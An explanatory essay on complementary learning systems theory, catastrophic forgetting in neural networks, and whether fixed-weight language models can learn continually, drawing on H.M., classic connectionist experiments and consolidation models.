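# Complementary learning systems and catastrophic forgetting as a barrier to general AI

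## The argument and the ideas it depends on

Complementary learning systems (CLS) theory holds that mammals need two learning systems to remember: the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe, which quickly records single events, and the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which slowly builds up general knowledge. The argument for this division comes partly from artificial neural networks. A network that has learned one thing and then trains on another can abruptly lose the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting (in older papers, catastrophic interference). Some neuroscientists and AI researchers infer that an AI system built on one slowly trained network cannot keep learning, and therefore cannot become artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with human-level ability across all kinds of intellectual work.

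An office example illustrates the kind of failure the argument describes. Suppose a clerk spends a morning teaching a language model how a firm handles its invoices, including which supplier codes are out of date, which sums need a second signature, and whom to ask when an order number is missing. By noon the model follows the procedures well. The next morning the clerk opens a new session and the model follows none of them, because it has retained nothing from the day before. The clerk must explain everything again or supply notes.

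AI companies design their products around this. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, part of the manual for the programming agent Claude Code, every session "begins with a fresh context window", and knowledge carries over through instruction files that people write and notes that the model writes for itself. Anthropic advises users to add to the instruction file when the model makes the same mistake a second time, or when they repeat a correction from the last session. It recommends a limit of 200 lines for instruction files because the model follows longer ones less reliably, and Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's own notes.

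### Weights, context and continual learning

The clerk's problem arises because a language model stores what it learns in the weights of a neural network. The network is a web of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, which is an adjustable number. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes on an output that depends on the sum. During training, a program compares the network's final output with a target (for a language model, usually the next piece of a text) and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training repeats this step a vast number of times.

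Once the developer deploys the model, its weights usually stop changing, and every user gets the same ones. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, call a system "frozen" if nothing about it adapts, so that the same input produces the same spread of possible outputs for any user at any time. Most products are no longer fully frozen, because they keep some record of the conversation, but their weights usually are. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) describes deployed agents as largely static because what they take in during one interaction does not by itself improve what they do in the next.

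The context window, which holds the text and other input that the model can use at one time, does change during a session. The clerk's explanations went there. Through in-context learning, a model can adapt a great deal to what the window contains without any change to its weights. The window empties when the session ends.

Developers leave a model's weights fixed partly because new training can damage old abilities, which is the subject of this dispute, and partly because updates are expensive. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on how the field has changed since large language models arrived, lists the cost and technical difficulty of updating a model often, or differently for each user, as practical obstacles that do not imply a flaw in the learning methods. Fixed weights alone are therefore weak evidence that a network could not go on learning.

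Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without the loss of earlier abilities. The change may be in the weights or outside them, and much confusion comes from not saying which. Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems by where the adaptation happens: in the context window, in an outside store that the system can write to and read from in later sessions, or in the system's own parameters, which include the weights. They count adaptation within a single session as continual learning, but it does not meet the definition above because the improvement does not last. They exclude a company's new model versions and one-off retraining at a user's request, because in neither case does the system adapt by itself to its own experience.

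### Storing a fact, using it and getting better

"Learning" also covers several achievements, and a model can manage one without the others. In the invoice example, the model has stored a rule if it can repeat that large payments need two signatures. It uses the rule if, without being reminded, it stops a large payment that has only one signature. It has got better at the work if, several hundred invoices later, it makes fewer mistakes on awkward cases that no rule covers.

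Language models can store a fact and fail to use it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on invented facts, one at a time, and then asked questions without supplying the fact. For example, they asked whether a vessel made of Zorvathine, an imaginary metal that melts below −10 °C, would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under lenient grading, an answer could pass by repeating the melting rule, while strict grading required the conclusion that the vessel would melt. When the training data repeated one statement in two fixed formats, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones, so the models could often state a fact that they could not apply. With 24 varied examples per fact (rewordings, questions and answers, and consequences), the gap shrank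 to 3 or 4 points. Training longer on the bare statement did not consistently improve results on questions that required applying it.

The same experiment also tested a version of the clerk's notes by putting the fact in the original model's prompt. Under lenient grading, the model answered 91% of the questions correctly with the fact and 4% without it. So for single facts, a note can do much of what changing the weights is supposed to do.

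Growing skill at a kind of work is harder to record in a note. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) argues that the field has focused too much on managing context and limiting forgetting, when the goal is to become more competent in a changing world. In the paper's comparison of methods, compressing the context made models more efficient but did little to improve their ability to learn new tasks. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of a mathematician who, after learning hundreds of concepts, picks up the next one faster and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. According to the essay, current language models are weakest at this sort of cumulative learning. Preventing forgetting would not produce it, because freezing a model's weights preserves what is stored in them but adds nothing new.

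### The patient H.M.

The idea that new and old memories depend on different parts of the brain owes most to H.M., a patient known in the scientific literature by his initials for half a century. On 1 September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both of H.M.'s temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to try to control epilepsy that had left him unable to work. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reported that H.M. no longer recognised the hospital staff. At home, his mother had to tell him where to find a lawn mower he might have used the day before. Half an hour after eating lunch in front of the psychologist Brenda Milner, he could not remember having eaten. In April 1955 he gave the date as March 1953.

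H.M.'s intelligence had not suffered. He scored 112 on an IQ test, against 104 before the operation, but only 67 on the corresponding memory scale. He had lost some memories from the three years before surgery, but his early memories seemed normal. Squire (2009), in *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience*, describes a later test with photographs of famous people. H.M. did badly on faces from the 1950s and 1960s, but at least as well as others his age on people who were in the news before his operation. The removed tissue therefore could not have stored that older knowledge, though it was evidently needed to form new memories of the same kind.

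He could still keep a three-digit number in mind for as long as 15 minutes by constantly rehearsing it, but he forgot the whole episode once his attention moved elsewhere. This resembles what happens to a language model between sessions, except that H.M. could still learn skills. Over three days he learned to trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, and he kept the skill although he had no memory of practising. A model with fixed weights does not improve even in this way unless something outside the weights records the practice.

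H.M.'s case is less clear evidence for the role of the hippocampus than textbooks can make it seem. The operation also removed most of his amygdala and part of the neighbouring cortex, and Squire notes that damage to the hippocampus alone causes considerably milder memory loss. Researchers also disagree about what his old memories show. In his seventies, H.M. could not narrate a single event from a particular time and place, and some researchers concluded that personal memories depend on the damaged region for as long as they last. Squire is wary of this conclusion because brain scans from those years showed new deterioration, and two other patients with very severe amnesia recalled remote episodes normally. Squire favors the usual explanation that, for some time after learning, the neocortex changes gradually until it can support the memory without that region, a process called consolidation.

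### Four premises

The argument from memory systems to the limits of AI has four steps:

1. A single network that learns quickly from a sequence of experiences overwrites what it knew.
2. Brains escape this with a fast store for particular events, together with consolidation.
3. Language models lack an equivalent.
4. Without an equivalent, a system cannot be generally intelligent.

Premise 1 depends heavily on the word "quickly". *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole. If the animal has a single network that learns in small steps, it will need several more encounters before it avoids the place. If the network makes large changes to its weights to fit the one encounter, those changes can damage what it had learned about other, harmless animals. The premise therefore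 claims a trade-off between learning quickly and preserving earlier knowledge, and it would be false if some training method, or size alone, let one network do both.

Premise 2 combines an observation with an explanation. The observation is that memories of events (episodic memory) depend at first on the hippocampal region and can later do without it. Evidence on this comes from amnesic patients such as H.M. For the explanation, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, ask why the brain doesn't write knowledge directly into the neocortex if it ends up there anyway. Their answer is that fast writing would badly damage what is already there, so the hippocampus keeps the new event and reinstates it repeatedly while the neocortex learns it bit by bit among other things. They drew that answer from simulations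 of artificial networks, so the brain is not fully independent evidence for premise 1. The amnesic patients show a division of labour, but the claim that forgetting is the reason for it rests on the same kind of network whose limits are in question.

Whether premise 3 is true depends on what counts as an equivalent. Anthropic describes Claude Code's instruction files and automatic notes as "two complementary memory systems", which is nearly the theory's own phrase. The program loads both into the context window as text, and neither changes the model's weights. Such notes can keep an event after one exposure, as the hippocampus does, but they do not by themselves teach anything to a slower learner. A sceptic will say that this teaching is essential. One reply is that a system that can find and reread its notes at any time may need it less.

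Premise 4 links memory to general intelligence, and whether it holds depends partly on how general intelligence is defined. In *Position*, Park (2026) argues that AGI requires an explicit memory of the hippocampal kind, and defines AGI as a general, human-level ability to learn, reason and apply knowledge across all cognitive tasks. Under this definition, a system that cannot learn durably is not AGI, whatever else it can do, but it is still open whether notes and context count as learning. Someone who instead defines general intelligence by the range of work a system can complete has to examine whether that work requires durable learning.

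### A strong and a weak reading

The conclusion has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that no system can be generally intelligent without the division between fast and slow learning. Kumaran and colleagues use similar terms when they summarise the theory as holding that intelligent agents "must possess two learning systems". Even the strong version doesn't rule out AGI, or a role for language models in it. It also leaves open whether the fast part has to be a neural structure inside the model or could be a well-maintained set of files outside it.

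On the weak reading, the lack of lasting learning is a serious deficit that engineering may remove. The clerk repeats the same explanations, and copies of the model in a thousand offices make the same mistake because none learns from the others' corrections. Yet the system may still do most of what people want from it. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* leans towards this reading. It describes continual learning as very important, and as something humans still do better, but not as obviously necessary for any particular goal. In its example, a mathematician may master a new field more efficiently than a language model, but the model may still find something new in it.

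A single AI system that was general by an agreed standard, but did not divide learning into fast and slow parts, would refute the strong reading. The weak reading claims that models perform worse without lasting learning. Testing it means measuring how much worse they do, on which kinds of work, and how much of the loss remains once they have notes, search and periodic retraining.

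## Why learning one thing after another overwrites the first

According to Premise 1, a single network that learns quickly from a sequence of experiences overwrites what it learned before. A unit with two weights is enough to show why this happens and when it does not.

### A unit with two weights

For two inputs, x = (x₁, x₂), the unit's output is

y = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The dot is shorthand for the sum on the right. The error e is the target t minus the output y, and a standard rule for reducing it changes the weights by

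Δw = η·e·x

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of each step. Each weight changes in proportion to its own input, so a weight whose input was zero stays as it is.

Suppose the unit has learned item A and then trains on item B. One step adds η·e_B·x_B to the weights. A plays no part in that step, but its output depends on the same weights and therefore changes by

Δy_A = η·e_B·(x_A·x_B)

The last factor, x_A·x_B, measures how much the two inputs overlap. If it is zero, no amount of training on B can change A's output. Otherwise, every correction to B's output also shifts A's, making it wrong if it was already right.

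Suppose a linear unit has two weights, both starting at zero, and a learning rate of 0.5. Item A is the input (1, 1) with target 1. The unit first outputs 0, so the error is 1. One training step moves the weights to (0.5, 0.5), which gives the correct output. Item B is the input (1, 0) with target 0. The unit outputs 0.5 for B, and further training on B alone lowers the first weight towards zero. The second weight does not change because its input is zero. By the time the output for B is correct, the output for A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

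| Training | Weights | Output for A (target 1) | Output for B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Then B alone | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B in turn | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The unit could have learned both items, since the weights (0, 1) satisfy both. Training on B alone never produces these weights because B is satisfied as soon as the first weight reaches zero, whatever the second weight is. Only an error on A can raise the second weight. When the two items alternate, which is called interleaved learning, each step on B lowers the first weight and each step on A raises both weights to make up the shortfall in A's output. After ten such rounds, A's output is 1 and B's is about 0.03, and the weights keep moving towards (0, 1).

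A lower learning rate would not have preserved A while the unit trained on B alone, because the weights would still have reached (0, 0.5), just in more steps. Learning slowly therefore protects old knowledge only if the old items keep appearing in training. This condition is missing from premise 1, which attributes the forgetting to speed.

Learning a new item that does not overlap with A leaves the output for A unchanged. For example, the item (1, −1) with target 1 has an overlap with A of 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0. Starting again from (0.5, 0.5), one step moves the weights to (1, 0), which gives 1 for the new item and still gives 1 for A.

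The rule also explains why extra practice doesn't help. Once the error on A is zero, further training on A changes nothing. The cognitive scientist Robert French noted the same weakness in larger networks. According to French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, a network that has practised an association 1,000 times forgets it as quickly as one that has practised it 100 times. ("Connectionist" was the usual word for neural networks in psychology at the time.)

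### Why networks need overlap

After learning A alone, the unit outputs 0.95 for the new input (1, 0.9). If the right answer is also 1, the unit is almost correct without any training on that input. For (1, −1), which does not overlap with A, it outputs 0, so training on A has not helped with that input. The product x_A·x_B determines both how much learning one item disturbs the other and how much it helps.

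French compares two extremes, a look-up table and a fully distributed network. The table stores each item in a separate place, so new entries never damage old ones, but it cannot respond to anything it has not stored. The network spreads each item over many shared units, which lets it generalise to new cases but also makes it forget catastrophically.

A network can damage its old knowledge by generalising from new facts. McClelland and colleagues trained a network on facts about plants and animals, then taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. When they presented the penguin facts alone, the network learned them quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as able to swim but not fly. Its answers improved slightly for fish, which do fit that description, but became much worse for other birds. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old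 ones at the same learning rate, the network took much longer to learn the penguin facts but showed hardly any interference with what it had already learned.

Psychologists and modellers call the wider difficulty the stability–plasticity problem. A memory has to be plastic enough to take in new things and stable enough to keep old ones. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, a review of the field's first decade, French (1999) credits the idea to Stephen Grossberg's work in the 1980s and treats catastrophic forgetting as a radical case of the problem. The adaptive resonance theory networks that Grossberg developed with Gail Carpenter assign an unfamiliar input to an unused unit, so the new item does not normally disturb the old ones.

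### Overlap inside larger networks

Most networks have one or more layers of "hidden" units between the input and the output. These networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, working backward layer by layer from the output. The formula for the single unit still describes the effect of changing the last set of weights, with the activity of the hidden units in place of the input. Two items with different inputs can therefore interfere if they activate the same hidden units.

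Different patterns usually activate some of the same hidden units. Murre (1992), in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*, notes that each pattern normally activates about half of the hidden layer, and that as few as two shared active units can be enough for the network to lose the earlier pattern almost completely. Adding hidden units does not help, because the number of shared units grows too. When Murre enlarged the hidden layer of a small network from 5 to 20 units, recall became slightly worse, if anything. Items learned together interfere less because backpropagation gives them distinct hidden patterns. It cannot do this for items from separate lists, whose hidden patterns are related almost at random.

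### Addition facts and word lists

Researchers knew from the start that new learning disturbs old learning in such networks, but they often described the effect as mild or easy to avoid. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how severe it could be by training a backpropagation network on simple arithmetic. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes their network as having 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, with each digit represented by three neighbouring active units. Digits that differ by one, such as 3 and 4, therefore shared two of their three units, and many problems overlapped heavily before training began.

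The network could learn all the sums when McCloskey and Cohen drew problems at random from the whole set. They then taught the sums in groups, closer to how a school would. The network first trained on the 17 sums that involve adding one (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right, then trained only on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Its score on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after a single pass through the twos and to 30% after two passes. According to French's review, the score was 1% after about ten passes, and the network got none of the ones right by the fifteenth.

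Some forgetting would have been normal, so McCloskey and Cohen's second test compared the network with people. It copied a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, in which people learned to answer each nonsense syllable in a list with an adjective, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned a second list that paired the same syllables with new adjectives. People forgot the first list gradually. According to McClelland and colleagues, they could still recall more than half of it when their learning of the second had levelled off. The network had lost practically all of the first list before it gave its first correct answer on the second.

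The design made interference likely because both lists used the same syllables. The only signal of which answer to give was an extra group of input units that marked the list in use. But people faced the same conflict and coped with it much better.

Animals may sometimes overwrite earlier learning too. French's review describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then 8 seconds after it, and then 40 seconds again. They relearned the 40-second interval no faster than they had learned the 8-second one. Rats that had first learned both intervals together could later switch between them rapidly. French suggests, as one reasonable interpretation, that learning the 8-second interval completely overwrote the 40-second one. If so, overwriting can happen even in an animal that has both a hippocampus and a neocortex.

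### Ratcliff's tests of recognition

Recognition is the ability to tell whether one has met an item before, which is a different task from recalling the answer to a question. In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) tested recognition with "encoder" networks, which learn to reproduce each studied item at their output and are counted as recognizing an item if the copy is close. When the networks studied items one after another, as people do in the standard experiments, they quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Their ability to tell studied items from new ones also fell as learning went on, or rose and then fell, whereas people get better at this with study.

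The second problem has a different cause from forgetting. A network that has learned to copy enough different patterns can end up copying whatever it receives. It reproduces both old and new items, so it appears to recognise everything. Noel and Amanda Sharkey later called this "catastrophic remembering". A remedy that preserves every old item by making the network more general can therefore still leave it unable to distinguish items it has seen from new ones.

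### What the critics objected to

Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the addition experiment and saw the same collapse in performance. The network still correctly answered an average of 8.6 of the 16 sums with one after one pass through the sums with two, and 2.8 after five passes. They objected to the conclusions drawn from this result.

They argued first that the network had not lost everything. After training it on the twos, they retrained it on the ones together with a new set, the threes. It relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes. Its score on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five. Similarly, after the unit with two weights is trained on B, its output for A is 0.5, so relearning A starts halfway to the target. A test that counts only correct answers does not measure what is left in the weights. However, the network could not use what was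 left until it was retrained on the old sums, and according to French's review, later work found deeper forgetting in other cases.

Hetherington and Seidenberg also objected to the training schedule, because teachers go back over the ones after children have moved on to the twos. They therefore trained a network in overlapping stages, phasing in each new set while gradually phasing out the earlier sets. After 35 further passes without any ones, the network still got 91% of them right.

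Murre tested whether this result would hold for other material, using a small network that learned to reproduce ten random patterns. When the patterns came strictly one at a time, the network reproduced them less well than it had before any training. Training on two blocks of five did less damage. Overlapping stages, in which the network revisited only the most recent patterns, were hardly better than the two blocks. The network did well when it rehearsed three or four patterns, picked at random from everything learned so far, alongside each new one. The schedule therefore matters, as the critics said, but the schedules that worked best kept bringing back old material, so the network still needed something outside it to store that material and present it again.

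Another objection is that McCloskey and Cohen's network began with random weights, while the people in the word-list experiment had used language all their lives. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a summary of a workshop on the subject, describes Phil Hetherington's attempt to correct for this by first training a network on many items of the same kind. McRae and Hetherington reported in 1993 that catastrophic interference disappeared after such training when the material was highly structured. French's review offers the intuitive explanation that once a network has learned the regularities of a subject, new examples mostly fit them and require little change to its weights. Of the objections, this one matters most for language models, because they train on vast amounts of text before anyone teaches them a new fact. It is less reassuring when a new fact contradicts the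 regularities, as with the bird that cannot fly.

### French's attempt to reduce overlap

If overlap causes forgetting, reducing it should help. French measured the overlap between two items by taking the smaller of their activities at each hidden unit and averaging over the units. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), this gives (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3. French then added a training step called activation sharpening. Each time an item is presented, the program slightly raises the activity of the one or two most active hidden units, lowers the rest, and adjusts the incoming weights to match. With the setting French used, an activity of 0.6 in a chosen unit rises to 0.68, and an activity of 0.4 in any other unit falls to 0.32. Over many repetitions, each item comes to depend on only a few units, so two items are less likely to share them.

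To test this, French trained a network with eight hidden units on eleven associations, taught it a twelfth, and counted how many training cycles it needed to relearn one of the first eleven. Ordinary backpropagation took 330 cycles on average. Sharpening one unit cut this to 81 and sharpening two cut it to 53, but with three it rose to 175, and with four the benefit almost disappeared. Relearning time broadly followed the measured overlap, as the theory predicts. Because the test measured relearning, it shows that old associations were easier to recover, not that the network had kept them.

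French expected sharpening to weaken generalisation, because a network that uses fewer units for each item has less information to generalise from. According to the 1999 review, networks with such sparse codes did generalise less well and had more trouble telling items apart, and sharpening worked only while the number of patterns was small. French later used a second network to produce hidden patterns that were both distributed and well separated, which significantly reduced forgetting. Murre concluded that every successful remedy of the period, including those that changed only the order of training, worked by reducing or avoiding overlap in the hidden layer.

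That conclusion comes from very small networks and may not carry over directly to large ones. When O'Neill and colleagues reduced the overlap between successive weight updates to a language model, the model's memory for earlier facts did not clearly improve, although the overlap they measured was tiny to begin with.

McClelland and colleagues took French's trade-off as a reason for having two learning systems, rather than looking for the best compromise within one network. By 1999 French also considered two interacting areas a possible solution, but warned that it was far from obvious that this was the only one.

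## How complementary learning systems theory says the brain avoids forgetting

The idea that the brain pairs a fast, temporary store with a slower, permanent one is older than the experiments on forgetting in networks. David Marr proposed it in a 1971 theory of the hippocampus. According to *Memory, modelling and Marr* (Willshaw, Dayan and Morris, 2015), Marr thought that the hippocampus memorises events as they happen during the day. Overnight, when no new sensations arrive, it passes them to the neocortex, which sorts them into categories. Marr estimated that events enter the store no faster than one a second, so it needs room for about 100,000, roughly the number of seconds in a day. It also has to recall a whole event from a fragment.

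Marr recognised that the neocortex would need a good sample of events before it could sort them, but he expected memories to transfer there from the hippocampus in a single night. But amnesia after hippocampal damage can reach back 15 years or more. McClelland and colleagues therefore set out to explain both why the brain needs a temporary store and why the transfer is so slow.

### One memory's route through the system

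One of their examples is a person watching Neil Armstrong step onto the moon on live television at a party for a grandfather's 70th birthday. The pictures, the words and the relatives in the room produce a pattern of activity across many areas of the neocortex, which slightly alters the connections between the neurons involved. These changes make the same processing a little easier next time, but they are far too small to bring back the scene.

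The pattern also reaches the hippocampus through the entorhinal cortex. The entorhinal cortex is much smaller than the regions that feed into it, so the hippocampus probably receives a compressed version, which McNaughton called a "summary sketch". Compression can lose little because experience is repetitive. Someone who already knows what parties and televisions are like needs to record only what was particular to this party. McClelland and colleagues suggest that the slowly learned connections into and out of the hippocampus may hold the general knowledge needed to compress and unpack a memory. That would help explain why people remember material much better when it fits a familiar structure.

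Only a small proportion of neurons in the hippocampus fire in any one situation, and each responds to a combination of features. In recordings from rats in an eight-arm maze, a typical neuron in CA3, a hippocampal area, fired far more selectively than a typical neuron in the entorhinal cortex. This sparse firing gives similar events different codes, which is called pattern separation. O'Reilly and Norman write in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory* that hippocampal areas fire much more sparsely than the neocortex, and that mathematical analysis shows that sparser activity reduces overlap between codes.

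Two unrelated patterns that each activate half of 10,000 neurons share about 2,500 of them, but if each activates only 2%, they share about four. New learning disturbs old learning through shared neurons. Because its sparse patterns share so few, the hippocampus can make large changes to record the party without damaging its record of the day before. Each memory has to last there until the neocortex has learned it, even as new ones keep arriving. Sparse codes generalise poorly, as French found, but in this theory the neocortex does most of the generalising.

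Marr's model of the hippocampus did not separate patterns, although his model of the cerebellum did. Researchers now usually attribute pattern separation to the dentate gyrus, a region of the hippocampal formation that passes signals to CA3. Willshaw and colleagues describe rats that had learned to tell apart the locations of two objects. After damage to the dentate gyrus, the rats did worse the closer together the objects were. In another experiment, mice without a working receptor for learning in that region could learn to fear a place where they had received a shock, but could not distinguish it from a similar place.

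The hippocampus stores a memory of the party by strengthening connections between neurons that are active together. Neuroscientists can produce lasting strengthening, called long-term potentiation, by stimulating the connections electrically. Drugs that prevent long-term potentiation stop rats from learning new locations but leave their memory of old ones intact. According to the theory, a single experience can leave a usable memory, though some memories may need several repetitions.

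The strengthened connections turn the pattern into an attractor, a state the network settles into when it starts from something close. If a cousin mentions the birthday a month later, the reminder activates part of the stored pattern and the connections activate the rest, which is called pattern completion. Pathways back to the neocortex then roughly recreate the original activity there, and the person remembers Armstrong's words. Pattern completion failed in mice that lacked the same receptor in CA3. They could find a hidden platform in a pool of water when all the usual landmarks were visible, but had trouble when only one remained.

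The hippocampus can also reinstate a pattern while the person is reminiscing, resting or asleep. Each reinstatement changes the neocortical connections a little more, until the neocortex can produce the pattern by itself. The neocortex retains the parts of a memory that recur. If Armstrong's words recur in many settings without the party where the person heard them, the neocortex keeps the words and loses the memory of the party. McClelland and colleagues call the hippocampus the "teacher" of the neocortex only in the sense that it supplies examples, which the neocortex learns to represent in its own way.

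### What the penguin network already knew

The penguin simulation tested what happens when new facts are added to an organised body of knowledge. McClelland and colleagues trained a network that David Rumelhart had designed in 1990 on simple statements about living things. It had an input unit for each concept and one for each of four relations: "is a", "has", "can" and "is". Each output unit stood for a possible way to complete a statement. Given "robin" and "can", for example, the network had to turn on "grow", "move" and "fly". Signals from every concept passed through the same eight units, so their activity served as the network's internal code for each concept.

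The training material covered four plants (oak, pine, rose and daisy), four animals (robin, canary, salmon and sunfish) and the categories they belong to. The inputs for robin and canary were no more alike than those for robin and oak, so the network had to learn the resemblance from the statements, which gave robins and canaries many of the same properties.

The network went through the material 500 times, and its weights changed slightly after each statement. After 25 passes, its codes were still close to random, and the oak's code was more like the canary's than the pine's. After 200 passes, the codes separated plants from animals. By the end, they also paired the two trees, the two flowers, the two birds and the two fish.

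This organisation let the network infer facts it had not been taught. The researchers added a sparrow and taught the network only what kind of thing a sparrow is, mixing this with the old material. The network formed a code for the sparrow similar to those for the robin and canary. It then correctly answered questions about the sparrow's other properties wherever those two birds were alike.

The penguin, which swims but cannot fly, was harder because it broke the pattern. The researchers started from the weights reached after 500 passes and trained the network either on the penguin facts alone (focused training) or on those facts mixed with the full set of old statements. They measured the error on all 15 old "can" items as the number of penguin presentations rose to 100.

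As the previous section described, only focused training did serious damage, mostly to answers on which the penguin differed from what the network had already learned, such as whether a robin can fly. Interleaved training took longer, partly because the network also had to train on all the other statements and partly because it learned less from each penguin presentation. Training on the old statements kept correcting the shared weights, so the network could adjust its codes for related animals and accommodate the penguin as an exception.

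The learning rate was the same in both cases, so a slow neocortex would not be enough to protect a brain from forgetting. The brain would also need a continuing supply of old material.

McClelland and colleagues thought that real brains showed the same effect. The neuroscientist Michael Merzenich had told them that highly repetitive movements could make neurons in the relevant part of the sensory cortex respond too much alike, and that the affected limb then lost coordination. Therapy with a mixture of exercises could correct the condition in monkeys and people. The parallel is suggestive, but it concerns the control of movement and does not show that learning one fact erases others.

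### Why the neocortex learns slowly

If mixing in old examples protects old knowledge, there must be another reason the neocortex learns slowly. McClelland and colleagues argue that a learner can infer little about the general structure of the world from a single experience, so it has to combine many experiences to find what they have in common.

Suppose a learner wants to estimate how often birds fly. It keeps one number, w, and after each sighting changes it by

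Δw = ε(x − w)

where x is 1 if the bird flies and 0 if it does not, and ε is the learning rate. If nine birds in ten fly, w should be 0.9. With a learning rate of 1, w simply records the last bird seen. With a rate of 0.5, a single penguin cuts a correct estimate of 0.9 to 0.45. With a rate of 0.01, the estimate falls only to 0.891.

A low rate works because w becomes an average over many sightings, with the most recent weighted slightly more. It also makes learning slow. Starting from zero at a rate of 0.01, the learner needs about 230 sightings to cover nine-tenths of the distance to the right answer. Faint regularities require even more data. In a simulation by Ralph Linsker of how visual neurons develop, the network had to sample about 8,000 input patterns to determine which way to change its weights.

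Small steps have another advantage in networks with several layers. Training calculates the best change to each weight as if the other weights were fixed, but then changes all of them. Large changes work against one another, and the weights can swing back and forth.

The best learning rate may change over a lifetime. To keep an exact running average, a learner should move all the way to the first observation, halfway to the second, a third of the way to the third, and so on. McClelland and colleagues suggest that the neocortex may similarly learn fast in childhood and slow down later. This might help explain why adults remember almost nothing from their first years. The neocortex may have changed its codes so much since then that it can no longer decode what the hippocampus stored. They also allow for some fast learning outside the hippocampus where survival depends on it, as when an animal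 links a taste with being sick.

### Why older memories survive hippocampal damage

H.M.'s brain damage impaired memories formed shortly before it but spared older ones, a pattern neurologists call graded retrograde amnesia. McClelland and colleagues drew much of their evidence from animals, because experimenters can choose when the damage occurs.

In a 1992 experiment by Kim and Fanselow, rats in an unfamiliar chamber heard a tone and received a shock 15 times. The experimenters damaged the hippocampus of some rats 1, 7, 14 or 28 days later and performed sham operations on others. A week after surgery, they returned each rat to the chamber and measured how long it froze in fear. Rats whose hippocampus was damaged after one day showed hardly any fear of the chamber. Rats with a longer delay before the damage showed more fear. All of them still feared the tone.

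In Kim and Fanselow's experiment, rats with hippocampal damage remembered an older event better than a recent one, as did animals in two other experiments. Something must have strengthened the memory outside the hippocampus while the hippocampus was still intact. Graded amnesia could also arise without any transfer between brain areas if the brain made two records at the time of the event, one in the hippocampus that faded quickly and one elsewhere that faded slowly. Damage to the hippocampus would then matter less as time passed, because less of the hippocampal record would remain to lose. But the record outside the hippocampus would only have faded, so animals with the damage could never remember an older event better than a recent one.

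McClelland and colleagues describe this process with two equations. The strength of the hippocampal trace, S_h, fades at a steady rate D_h:

S_h(t) = S_h(0)·e^(−D_h·t)

The cortical trace, S_c, changes at each time step by

ΔS_c = C·S_h·(1 − S_c) − D_c·S_c

Here C is the rate of consolidation, which combines how often the hippocampus reinstates a memory with how much the neocortex learns each time. A stronger hippocampal trace produces more reinstatements, so the cortical trace grows faster. The factor (1 − S_c) slows this growth as the cortical trace nears its maximum of 1, and the last term represents forgetting in the neocortex.

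For Kim and Fanselow's rats, the fitted starting strengths were 0.8 in the hippocampus and 0.03 in the neocortex. The daily rates were 0.05 for hippocampal decay, 0.04 for consolidation and 0.011 for cortical decay. On the first day, the cortical trace gains 0.04 × 0.8 × 0.97 and loses 0.011 × 0.03, so it rises from 0.03 to about 0.06. Repeating the calculation for each day gives the values below. The last column is the chance that at least one trace produces the right response, which the model uses for an animal with an intact brain.

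| Days since the shocks | Hippocampal trace | Cortical trace | Intact brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 14 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 28 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

Removing the hippocampus leaves only the cortical trace. If it is removed one day after learning, almost no memory remains, but if it is removed after 28 days, the animal keeps most of what it would have remembered with the hippocampus intact. The intact brain also forgets over this period, although real rats given sham operations showed only a slight and unreliable decline.

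As the hippocampal trace fades, the cortical trace grows more slowly each week, so the neocortex has to learn a memory before the hippocampus loses it. Features that an event shares with many others are more likely to last, since the neocortex may already have learned them. Details peculiar to the event need more reinstatements and often disappear first. This would explain why old memories tend to keep the gist of an event and lose its particulars.

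The good fit is weak evidence by itself, because the model has five adjustable numbers and was fitted to only eight group averages from the rat experiment. The fitted numbers also vary widely. Hippocampal decay is 0.25 a day for rats that learned a food preference from another rat, and 0.001 a day for people's memories of television shows that had run for a single season. McClelland and colleagues suggest that the strength of the experience, the species and the age of the learner may all affect the rate. They found some independent support in measurements of long-term potentiation, which fades by about 0.28 a day after weak stimulation and 0.05 a day after strong stimulation, close to the decay rates fitted to the food and shock experiments.

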